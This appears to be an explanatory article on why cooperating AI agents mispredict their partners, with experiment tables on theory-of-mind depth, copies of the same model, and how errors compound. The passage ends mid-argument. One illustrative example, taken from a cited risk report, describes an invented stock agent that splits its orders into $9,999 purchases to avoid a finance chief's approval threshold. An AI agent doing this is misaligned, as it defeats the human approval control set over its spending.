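# Mispredicting Partners in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems: How Errors Spread and How Feedback Limits Them

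## How cooperating agents use predictions of one another

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of agents that work towards one goal while each chooses its own actions. An agent can be anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a card game, or a large language model (LLM) with access to software tools. Because the outcome depends on what all the agents do together, an agent can rarely choose well without predicting what the others are about to do, so it makes a prediction and plans around it. If the prediction is wrong, the joint result may be poor even if the plan was sensible given that prediction.

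The problem dates back at least to the 1990s literature on multi-agent planning, and it is now also a practical one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, reports that organisations already run LLM agents in production and that these agents are beginning to interact across business units and between companies.

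### One reward, separate choices

A task is fully cooperative when all agents share the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model, called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, and all agents act at the same time, with each agent i choosing an action aᵢ based only on what it has observed itself. The state and the *joint action* a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward R(s, a), which goes to the team as a whole. Each agent then receives a new observation of its own, and the next step begins. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed and done so far. Solving the task means finding one policy per agent so that together they earn the highest expected total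 reward.

The reward depends on all of a, but agent i controls only aᵢ. Its *partners*, the other agents that share the goal and choose their own actions, control the rest. An agent predicts a partner's actions using a *partner model*, which can be a policy learned from data, a probability distribution over actions, or a description in words. The LLM agents in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) use descriptions in words. The language model first writes down what the partner will probably do next, then uses that text as part of its input when choosing the agent's own action.

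An agent can also predict its partner without any data about the partner, by asking what it would do next itself and expecting the same of the partner. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) examines a robot agent and a human agent that work together and try to predict the type and arguments of each other's next action (roughly, what is done and to which object). The paper suggests, as a plausible reading of its accuracy figures, that some of the LLMs it tested predict by this kind of self-projection once both agents hold the same beliefs about the objects around them. Self-projection should work to the extent that the partner decides in the same way.

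Given a prediction, the agent looks for its *best response*, the action with the highest expected team reward if the prediction is right. For two agents, Q(s, a₁, a₂) is the total reward the team can expect, with later rewards discounted, when the agents choose a₁ and a₂ in state s. If agent 1 predicts that its partner will choose â₂, its best response is the a₁ that makes Q(s, a₁, â₂) largest. If it assigns probabilities to several partner actions, it chooses the a₁ that maximises the average of Q weighted by those probabilities. If the prediction is wrong, the best response to it can be the worst action available.

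Two more terms come from psychology. *Theory of mind* is reasoning about another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions in order to predict its actions. A *belief*, in this literature, is an agent's set of probabilities, or its stated assumption, about a partner's type, knowledge or plan. Theory of mind comes in orders, and Mu and colleagues define them recursively:

- An agent of order 0 ignores the partner's reasoning. It treats the partner as part of the environment and picks the action that looks best in the current state.
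- An agent of order 1 assumes a partner of order 0, works out what such a partner would do, and plays the best response to that.
- An agent of order k assumes a partner of order k−1, and so on up.

They stop at order 2, partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason at higher orders. Higher orders don't guarantee better predictions, since an agent of order k is right about its partner only if the partner behaves as an agent of order k−1 would.

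### Why knowing the best plan is not enough

If a task had a single best joint action and every agent could compute it, each agent would do its own part and could easily predict that the others would do theirs. Prediction becomes harder when several joint actions tie for best.

Amato notes that when every agent can see the full state, a planner can solve the problem as if one agent controlled everybody and then give each agent its part of the solution. This works because the planner chooses between equally good plans once, for the whole team. If two agents instead solve the problem separately, they might find the same two optimal plans but pick different ones. Each would then carry out its half of a different plan, and the halves wouldn't fit together. Both agents would have calculated correctly, and the only fact each lacked would be which plan its partner had picked.

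*Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) is an early treatment of this difficulty in tasks that run over many steps. In these tasks, the risk of failing to coordinate later also affects earlier decisions. To decide whether to move towards a situation, an agent must know what the situation is worth, and if it contains an unresolved tie, its worth depends on whether the agents will coordinate once they get there. Boutilier extended value iteration, the textbook method for computing what each state is worth, by adding the state of the agents' coordination mechanism, such as a convention they are still settling on, to the state of the world. An agent can then estimate its chances of coordinating now and later, and decide whether to take on a coordination problem or avoid it.

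Agents can make one another easier to predict by training together, communicating, or agreeing on rules beforehand. Prediction matters most when they have done none of these. Researchers call this case zero-shot coordination, where an agent must work with a partner it has never seen.

### The loop

Reid and colleagues describe the working cycle of a present-day LLM agent as plan, act, observe, repeat. An agent that models its partners needs two more steps, one before planning and one after observing:

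1. Predict what the partner will do.
2. Plan a best response to that prediction.
3. Act.
4. Observe what the partner did.
5. Correct the partner model, the plan, or both, and go round again.

Mu and colleagues' agents follow this pattern closely. They generate several candidate predictions, choose one based on past accuracy, and respond to it. They then compare every candidate with what the partner actually did and adjust each candidate's accuracy score.

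A *misprediction* is a prediction that differs from what the partner does, or a probability far from the true one. If an agent predicts that its partner will wait and the partner goes, a single observation is enough to reveal the error. If it predicts that the partner will wait with probability 0.9 and the partner goes, the prediction may have been wrong or the agent may have been unlucky, and it takes repeated observations to tell which. In both cases, the observation comes after the action, so correction can improve the next round but can't undo a collision.

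### Two robots at a doorway

In the smallest example that has all of these parts, two robots arrive from opposite sides at a doorway that fits only one. Each must choose, at the same moment, to go or wait. The team's reward is as follows.

| | Partner goes | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −20 | 10 |
| Robot waits | 10 | 0 |

There are two best joint actions, each worth 10, and they differ only in who goes first. Let p be the probability that the partner waits. Then:

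- going is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20;
- waiting is worth 10(1 − p) + 0 × p = 10 − 10p.

The two are equal when 40p = 30, so going is the better choice only when p is above 0.75. The threshold is well above one half because wrongly going loses more than wrongly waiting. If both agents go, the agent gets −20 instead of the 10 it would have got by waiting, a loss of 30. If both wait, it gets 0 instead of the 10 it would have got by going, a loss of 10. The threshold is therefore 30/(30 + 10). It would rise to about 0.86 if a collision yielded −50 instead of −20, and fall to 0.5 if a collision yielded 0.

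Now suppose the robot mispredicts its partner. The partner waits half the time, but the robot's partner model puts the probability of waiting at 0.9. The robot calculates an expected 7 points for going and 1 for waiting, so it goes. The true expected value of going is 30 × 0.5 − 20 = −5, while that of waiting is 5. The misprediction therefore lowers the team's expected score by 10 points.

Suppose the model predicts 0.6 instead. The prediction is still wrong, but the robot now compares −2 for going with 4 for waiting, and it waits, as it would if it knew the true probability, so it loses no points. In this game a misprediction matters only if it and the true probability, p, fall on opposite sides of 0.75. The expected loss is then the distance between 40p and 30. If the partner really waits 70% of the time, a robot that is certain the partner will go is off by 0.7 and loses nothing, while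 a robot that predicts 0.8 is off by only 0.1 and loses 2 points. A partner model's average error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) extend this point by deriving a break-even accuracy, below which a team does better to ignore its predictions. This threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong action.

When both robots make predictions, whether one robot's belief is dangerous depends on what the other believes. If each believes the other will wait with probability 0.9, each compares an expected payoff of 7 for going with 1 for waiting. Both go, and they collide for −20. Mu and colleagues give the everyday example of two drivers on a narrow road who both swerve to the same side to avoid each other. If only the first robot holds this belief and the second expects its partner to go, the first goes and the second waits.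 The first robot's belief then comes true, and the team earns the full 10. If each robot expects the other to go, both wait and the team gets 0.

Copies of the same agent are especially prone to this, because whatever leads one copy to expect the other to wait will tend to lead the other to expect the same. Beaumaster and Schrater mention the finding that teams built from a single language model fall into what they call a symmetry trap, in which every agent forms the same prediction of the others. In the doorway example, two identical robots that cannot tell their roles apart can do no better than randomise, each waiting with the same probability q. The team's expected reward is then 20q(1 − q) − 20(1 − q)², which peaks at 2.5 when q = 0.75. A simple rule such as "the robot on the north side goes first" earns the team 10.

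That gap of 7.5 points also illustrates Boutilier's point. Suppose one robot could take a detour that avoids the meeting and earns the team 5 points. The doorway is the better plan if the rule is in place, but the detour is better without it, because the doorway is then worth at most 2.5 points to two identical robots.

### Two failures that look similar

Both robots know everything about the doorway, including where it is, how wide it is and the harm a collision would do, but they can still collide if they mispredict each other. Misprediction is therefore different from *not knowing the state of the world*. If the door is locked and neither robot knows it, the team will fail even if each predicts the other perfectly. The robots would then need better information about the door, and a better partner model would not help.

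But real tasks tend to mix the two. When agents see only part of the world, an agent may know its partner's policy exactly and still be unsure of the partner's next action, because it doesn't know what the partner has just seen. Partial observability also makes planning far harder. Amato compares the fully and partially observable problems by counting policies. Once each agent must act on its own history of observations, the number of joint policies a planner would have to search grows roughly doubly exponentially with the length of the task.

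The other related failure is having different goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, distinguishes this from bad prediction. It uses "deficient theory of mind" for agents that make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or do, and "mixed motive dynamics" for agents whose separate objectives conflict. It illustrates each with an invented retail company.

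In the prediction case, a sales agent forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same. Meanwhile, the pricing agent raises prices by 250% to profit from the surge, and demand collapses as the stock arrives. In the goals case, a stock agent must keep products available, while a cash agent must avoid tying up cash in unsold stock. The stock agent raises its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks everything as critical, and the cash agent demands the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. In response, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

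It helps to ask what a correct prediction would have changed. If the inventory agent had foreseen the price rise, it would have ordered far fewer consoles and avoided most of the loss. The example also involves a difference in goals, since only the pricing agent's job is to maximise margins, but the wrong assumption about price was the main cause. In the dispute over cash, a correct prediction helps only the agent that makes it. The stock agent knows exactly what the approval rule will do to a large order, so it splits the order up.

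## Why predictions of partners go wrong

An agent can know everything relevant to its task, share its partner's goal, and still predict that partner badly. In recent experiments with language-model agents, this happened for three main reasons. The partner reasoned more or less deeply than the agent assumed, was a copy of the agent making the same prediction at the same time, or had different knowledge than the agent assumed.

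### Mismatched depth of reasoning

An agent of order k assumes its partner has order k−1 and plays the best response. In state s, it chooses the action πₖ(s), which is the a that maximizes Q(s, πₖ₋₁(s), a), where πₖ₋₁(s) is the action it predicts for its partner. The recursion ends at π₀, which involves no prediction. Mu and colleagues call two agents *aligned* if their orders differ by exactly one. The higher-order agent then predicts its partner correctly and plays the best response to its actual behavior, so the pair should coordinate even if the other agent's prediction is wrong. Two agents of the same order are misaligned because each assumes the other's order is one lower than it is.

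To test this, they fixed the orders of two agents running Llama 3.3 70B and ran every pairing 30 times. The simplest task was a 15-round game in which each agent picks A or B. The agents get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum is 75. In one version, an agent remembers only its partner's last choice, and in the other it sees a running count of the partner's choices. The agents also did two grid tasks, in which they must reach separate goals without blocking each other, and played a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* with one pot in a symmetrical kitchen. The table gives both figures where the result depended on which agent was player 1.

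| Orders | A/B game, last choice (points) | A/B game, running count (points) | Grid 1 (steps, limit 30) | Grid 2 (steps, limit 30) | Overcooked (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 / 0 | 16.0 / 22.0 | 28.2 / 30.0 | 30.0 / 29.9 | 95.0 / 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 8.1 / 7.1 | 44.2 / 43.8 |
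| 1 and 2 | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 6.1 / 5.9 | 7.1 / 7.9 | 48.9 / 51.0 |

The zeros in the first column follow from the definition. Suppose both agents have just chosen A and scored nothing.

- An order-0 agent looks at its partner's A, treats it as fixed, and switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects its partner to make exactly that switch, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent expects its partner to reason like an order-1 agent and stay with A, so it switches to B.

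Two order-1 agents therefore both stay with A. Each sees that its partner didn't switch as predicted, but an agent with a fixed order can't revise its assumption about its partner, so the same thing happens 15 times in a row. Two order-0 agents also fail, but by switching to B together and then back to A together. If one agent stays and the other switches, their choices differ for the rest of the game.

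In this game, then, an agent's choice depends on whether its order is odd or even. An order-3 agent would stay, as an order-1 agent does, and should do well with an order-0 partner even though their orders are three apart. An agent can also predict its partner's action correctly from a wrong belief about the partner. When orders 1 and 2 are paired, the order-1 agent wrongly takes its partner for an order-0 agent but correctly predicts that it will switch.

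The contrast between 75 and 0 overstates how badly misaligned pairs would do in ordinary play. Mu and colleagues started every run from a failed round, because random opening choices would have made the agents differ about half the time, and pairs that differ tend to keep differing. The scores therefore measure whether a pair can escape from a failure. Escaping by chance was unlikely because the agents ran at a low sampling temperature, which makes a language model's output less random. Some misaligned pairs with running counts did escape. When agents keep switching together, the counts even out and no longer favour either choice, so a random choice can separate them. Two order-1 agents never switch, so they stayed at 0.

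The effect is much weaker when there are more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third action, C, still scored the agents for choosing different actions, and raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. An order-1 agent that expects its partner to move from A to B can now respond with A or C, so two such agents need not repeat A forever. A wrong prediction also does less harm, since an agent that stays with A because it expects its partner to pick B succeeds just as well if the partner picks C.

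When agents remembered only the last choice, misaligned pairs now scored between 40.5 and 66.0, and aligned pairs between 46.5 and 74.0. Two agents choosing at random would differ two thirds of the time and score 50, so the worst aligned pairing, order 1 with order 2, did slightly worse than chance. The results suggest that depth matters most when there are few good joint actions and the agents choose predictably, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the number of actions and the temperature because both changed together. Since any fixed order suits only some partners, Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order during play.

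### Copies that predict each other

Two copies of one agent reason to the same depth, so by this account they are always misaligned. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such copies act at the same time without exchanging messages. This is the symmetry trap that Beaumaster and Schrater mention. The copies collide on targets they should divide between them, and anything that makes them choose different targets also separates them when they should act together.

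The paper's test environment, DivvyBench, reduces each step to choosing a target, such as a ball to pick up or a room to search. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, and an episode succeeds only if they take all eight. In the division setting, the agents take their targets if they choose different ones, but collide and get nothing if they choose the same one. The paper calls this setting "Competitive", although the agents share a goal. In the convergence setting, the agents take a target only when both choose it in the same step. A mixed setting includes both types of target. Both agents see the same scene and receive the same prompt, except for one line that names one Leader and the other Follower.

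Suppose two copies of an agent are trying to go for different balls, and a red ball stands out most, followed by a blue one. If they use theory of mind, each expects the other to go for red, so both go for blue and collide. They then see the same evidence, correct their beliefs in the same way, and can collide again.

Yuan and colleagues found that agents in the convergence setting predicted their partner's target with over 90% accuracy. In the division setting, they were right 34% of the time on the first step and about 30% of the time afterwards, when they could also see the partner's earlier actions. The accuracy of a more elaborate method, which tests hypotheses about the partner's strategy, likewise fell from 43% to 30%. The accurate predictions in the convergence setting were largely unnecessary, since agents that made no predictions already succeeded in 96.7% of episodes there.

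There is also a mathematical limit on how well copies can divide targets. Suppose N agents each draw a target independently from the same probability distribution over K targets. The chance that they all draw different targets is highest when the distribution is uniform, and it is then

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N−1)/K).

Suppose two agents choose independently among K targets, with the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K. They pick the same target with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K², which is at least 1/K. With eight targets, the chance that they pick different ones is at most 7/8. They then face six targets, then four, then two, so the chance that they pick different targets at all four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. This bound holds for any model and any temperature, as long as the two agents' probabilities stay the same as each other's at every step.

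The limit doesn't explain most of the failures, however, because the ten-step budget leaves room for six collisions. Two agents that chose uniformly at random among the remaining targets would finish about 98% of division episodes in time. The agents that used theory of mind finished 72.7%, and those that made no prediction finished 40.7%. They did worse because they kept favouring the same targets. Random choice would solve this problem but would almost never succeed in the convergence setting, where two agents facing eight targets would match only once in eight tries on average. The problem is most serious for a team that must both divide targets and converge on them.

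If similar reasoning causes the errors, partners who reason differently should do better, and on the whole they did. Yuan and colleagues paired an agent that makes no prediction with one that does, roughly order 0 with order 1. In the division setting, this pair succeeded 97.3% of the time, more often than two agents of either type. When the agents swapped places, they succeeded only 74.0% of the time, so a difference in reasoning helps but doesn't guarantee a good division.

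In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between matching and differing when agents knew they were facing copies of themselves. They told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play single-round games without communication. They scored each result so that 0 was the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (a standard benchmark for independent players), +1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Most open-weight models did reasonably well when the players gained by matching, but several scored below −0.5 when the players gained by differing.

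The two commercial models in the study largely avoided this trap. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players gained by differing. It is hard for copies that draw from one distribution to score that high, so the model probably used some difference between the two seats. That difference may have been the label, since one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. Whether a model falls into the trap therefore seems to depend on whether it uses such a difference. The models that fell into it were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

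### Dividing the work without a prediction

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Theory of Scene, that builds on this idea. It is a set of instructions added to the prompt and needs no training. The agent works out from the scene whether particular targets already belong to particular agents, and then whether each target requires several agents at once, one agent only, or a series of stages. It uses this to divide the work among the whole team, then carries out the part its role assigns. It does this without writing down a prediction of its partner.

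With eight balls, for example, both agents can list the balls in the same order. If they have to divide the balls, the Leader takes the first and the Follower takes the second. If they have to act together, both take the first. The table shows the share of episodes in which each method succeeded when every agent ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B.

| Method | Division | Convergence | Mixed | Average |
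|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Theory of mind helped on the division targets and hurt on the convergence targets. When two targets stand out equally, each copy breaks the tie on its own, so the copies' predictions can differ and send them to different targets. Yuan and colleagues also gave the theory-of-mind agents the same instructions for reading roles and targets, but still had them act on a prediction. This raised success to 88.7% in the division setting and lowered it to 68.7% in the convergence setting. The added instructions could affect an agent's action only through its prediction, and the two agents' predictions did not have to agree.

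Theory of Scene also improved results in two other environments. In *Overcooked*, output rose from 1.41 to 1.67 times that of agents without predictions. In GovSim, where five agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, the total harvest rose from 207 to 400.

In the division setting, the method needs some difference between the agents. At temperature 0, agents with identical role descriptions succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes. Labeling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and labeling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. In the convergence setting, where agents only need to meet and so don't have to differ, all three versions reached 100%.

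It also relies on an unstated expectation that the partner will read the scene and arrive at the same division. Yuan and colleagues note that agents with different reasoning styles may derive different divisions, for instance by ordering targets by name rather than by distance. This did little damage in their tests. Average success was 100% when the second agent ran Gemma 4 26B and 98.2% when it ran the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. It stayed above 97% when the second agent used a different reasoning method. Later steps help because a wasted step changes what both agents see and gives them another chance to agree.

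Differences in what the agents saw did more harm. When Yuan and colleagues showed the second agent the same targets in reverse order, Theory of Scene fell from 99.3% to 83.3% in mixed episodes. The effect on the other methods was far larger: agents without predictions fell from 96.7% to 0% in the convergence setting and rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in the division setting. They had apparently been choosing whichever target was listed first, so much of their earlier success at meeting, and of their failure to divide, came from seeing the targets in the same order.

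### Misjudging what the partner knows

An agent that predicts its partner by asking what it would do itself can go wrong simply because the partner has different information. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a word game to test this. Two copies of a model, each with its own profession, must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. The sensible choice depends on who knows what:

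- If both know the other's profession, *stitches* fits both of them.
- If the tailor knows that its partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the surgeon can't aim for *fabric* or *stitches*. Both should choose *scalpel*.
- If neither knows the other's profession, each should ignore its own and choose *bicycle*, the one word unrelated to either.

Rocca and colleagues ran 14 models through ten scenarios under each condition, with three different prompts. Every prompt stated who knows what, including what each player knows about the other's knowledge.

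Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game of the first two conditions. Most other models did so only about 20 to 30% of the time when knowledge was unequal. The informed player usually made the mistake, choosing its own word or the shared one as if the partner could do the same. In one example, a tailor reasoned that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, which the prompt had ruled out, and chose *fabric*. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. With that prompt, most models chose the expected word only 10 to 30% of the time, and their usual mistake was choosing the word for their own profession.

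An agent can make these errors even when it knows all the rules and its partner reasons exactly as it does. Using its own reasoning to predict the partner fails because that reasoning draws on knowledge the partner lacks. But knowing what the partner knows was not always enough, since in many of the failed games the models tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words.

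The study is small and has no human comparison, so it can't show how often people would settle on *bicycle*. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and classified the reasoning errors, but the success rates don't depend on its judgement.

### Misjudging what the partner finds obvious

Agents with equal knowledge may still disagree about which option stands out. Game theorists use the economist Thomas Schelling's term *focal point* for an option that people tend to choose independently. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared the focal points of more than 20 models with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using multiple-choice questions from an earlier human study. Participants either picked any option they liked, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match a partner who was trying to match them.

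The measure of agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options gives 5. When asked simply to pick an option, models agreed with one another more than people did. The models' advantage shrank when the task was to match a partner. They were still competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

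One Nottingham question offers champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People's agreement score rose from 1.46 when they picked freely to 4.33 when they had to match a partner, because nearly everyone switched to money. The models scored 2.80 when picking freely and 2.71 when matching, so the instruction to match made almost no difference. In another question, the options are years. People mostly chose 2000, while models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list, which would be a good focal point only for partners who also notice that it is prime.

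Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B and found no clear gain from more reasoning. When the model gave longer explanations, it often ended up choosing the first option on the list, although the researchers shuffled the list between runs. As in DivvyBench with the reversed targets, an agent that relies on position assumes that its partner sees the options in the same order.

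A cultural prompt, which placed the model in Nottingham and paired it with a person from there, raised agreement among the models to the human level or above. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, however, agreement on the Nottingham matching task was lower than among people alone, by 0.87 with the basic prompt and by 0.49 with the cultural one. The first figure overstates how badly the model misjudged people, because the basic prompt told it that its partner was another language model. The second is a better measure, since the model had been told to match a person from Nottingham.

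Agents sometimes assume that an option is focal when none is. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner, Bob, has to guess which. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses it 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

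Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob guesses, signalling scores more on average only when he reads the signal correctly more than 75% of the time, and the game has no rule for whether "on" means cat or dog. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each made an arbitrary choice and treated it as one its partner would share. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its reasoning that any rule would be arbitrary, then settled on "on" for cat as the usual convention. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed accordingly.

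Hayler and colleagues found that agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy, even though a model that finds one convention natural should be able to coordinate with itself. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of trials. After being told, it did so in about 5% and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal. Being told that its partner was a copy made the model more likely to rely on a shared convention, but it had no consistent convention to share. Stronger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often when they reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

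The newest evidence is more favourable. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had current models write their policies as computer programs, test each program with a copy of itself, and revise it. They then paired programs from separate runs. On one kitchen layout in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game, conventionally trained agents scored 172 with the partner they had trained with and 36 with a partner from another run. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 with a copy of themselves and 191 with a program from another run.

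Some gaps remained. On a layout where partners have to establish a convention during play, the scores of Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120, though those of Claude Fable 5.1's programs fell only from 231 to 218. More capable models generally wrote programs that worked better with unfamiliar partners, so part of the improvement probably comes from the models themselves. But these agents could also run and revise their policies many times before meeting a partner, whereas the agents in the cat-and-dog game had to choose without practice. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from this practice.

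## How one error grows over a plan and across a team

A plan with several steps and several partners depends on many predictions. Suppose an agent plans five steps ahead with three partners, predicts each partner's action at each step, and has an independent 5% chance of getting each prediction wrong. The plan requires 15 predictions, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. With one partner the chance would be 77%, and with three partners and ten steps it would be 21%. To have a 90% chance of making no mispredictions in the five-step plan with three partners, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.7% per prediction.

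These figures measure how often a plan includes a misprediction. Plans fail less often than that, because a misprediction doesn't always change the best response, as the doorway example showed. The figures are also calculated as if one error had no effect on the next, which is rarely true in a team.

### How one misprediction leads to the next

Suppose warehouse robot A expects robot B to take the left aisle, so A enters the right one. B takes the right aisle too, and they meet in the middle. A's plan has no step for this, and its model of B is likely to be less accurate here because it learned from runs with few such meetings. B didn't expect to meet A either, so it may wait, back out or look for another route, depending on what it now expects A to do. Robot C is waiting at the packing table for the parcel that B was bringing, so one misprediction has disrupted three robots' plans. One false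 report of a finished task can cause similar disruption in a team of LLM agents.

Researchers first analysed this effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns to reproduce recorded actions. Many partner models learn in the same way. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how a single agent's errors take it to states that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. Over T steps with error rate ε, the total error can then grow in proportion to T²ε, rather than Tε as it would if errors stayed independent. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for a whole team that imitates recorded joint actions.

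The number of mispredictions depends heavily on what happens after the first one. Suppose an agent has one partner and mispredicts it with probability 5% at each step until the first misprediction, after which the probability changes. The table gives the expected number of mispredictions.

| Chance of misprediction after the first one | 10-step plan | 20-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
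| 30% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 100% (the agent never recovers) | 2.4 | 7.8 |

A 10-step plan has a 60% chance of having no mispredictions in all three rows, so the rows differ only in the other 40% of cases. The last row is the worst case behind the T² result. In that row, doubling the plan's length more than triples the number of mispredictions, and would nearly quadruple it if first errors were rarer.

Long runs of LLM agents look more like the lower rows than the top one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a test in which a single agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made money, but every model tested sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. The agent has no partner, so the test is evidence about compounding errors in general, not about mispredicted partners.

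Dependence can also make a clean plan more likely. If whatever makes an agent wrong about one partner makes it wrong about the other two at the same step, the 15 chances of error in the first example shrink to five, and the chance of no misprediction rises from 46% to 77%. But each surprise then involves three partners at once. (Several agents can also share an error about the same partner, which a count of one agent's errors doesn't capture.)

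How fast a forecast drifts also depends on how sensitive the situation is to small differences. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a standard result for an agent that simulates k steps ahead, feeding each predicted state into the next prediction. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and one real step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, the forecast is off by at most

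ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With L = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2ε, however long the forecast. With L = 1, it can reach 10ε after ten steps, and with L = 1.5 it can reach 113ε. The proof assumes that all actions are fixed in advance. If partners react to what they see, the team can be much more sensitive to small errors, since a difference of a few centimetres may change which of two robots gives way at a crossing.

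### A bound on the error in a plan's value

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, worked out how far these errors can distort an agent's estimate of what its policy is worth. They extended a 2019 analysis by Janner and colleagues from one agent to several. In their setting, an agent learns one model of the environment and one model of each partner. It starts from a state that the team has really visited, simulates k steps from there, and trains its policy on the simulated experience. Such a simulation is called a *rollout*. The bound, in slightly simplified notation, is

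|η − η̂| ≤ 2 r_max [ k ε_m + (k + 1) Σⱼ εⱼ + γᵏ⁺¹ δ + γᵏ⁺¹ δ / (1 − γ) ].

The symbols mean the following:

- η is the expected return of the agent's policy in the real environment with the real partners, and η̂ is the return according to the rollouts. The proof scales both so that they read as an average reward per step.
- r_max is the largest reward, in absolute size, that a single step can give.
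- k is the number of simulated steps.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.
- ε_m is the error of the environment model, averaged over the situations that the current policies lead to, at the time step where this average is highest.
- εⱼ is the error of the model of partner j in the state where that model is worst, and Σⱼ adds these errors over all partners.
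- δ measures how far the policies of all the agents, including the planning agent, have moved since the team collected its data. It too takes each agent's worst state and adds up the results.

Each error is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a partner always does the same thing in a given state, εⱼ is the chance of mispredicting its action in the worst state.

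The part of the bound due to partner models is 2 r_max (k + 1) Σⱼ εⱼ. The factor is k + 1 because each of the k simulated steps can move the simulated states away from the real ones by up to the sum of the errors, and the partners' last actions add that sum once more. In the opening example, with three partners, errors of 0.05 each and five steps, this part is 2 × 6 × 0.15 = 1.8 times r_max. Rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, so average returns can differ by at most 2 r_max, and the bound rules out almost nothing. With errors of 0.01, this part would be 0.36 r_max for five steps and 0.66 r_max for ten.

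Short rollouts also add error, because they stay close to states that the team reached with its old policies. The two terms with δ account for this error, and they shrink as k grows. With γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's experiments, lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers these terms by 1.05 × 0.95ᵏ⁺¹ × δ, while the model errors add ε_m + Σⱼ εⱼ. So a longer rollout tightens the bound only if the models' combined error is smaller than roughly the drift in the agents' policies.

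### From a wrong estimate to a wrong choice

A limit on the error of these estimates also limits the loss from choosing the wrong plan. Suppose that for every plan it considers, predicted and real return differ by at most C. Let A be the plan with the highest predicted return and B the plan that is really best. Then:

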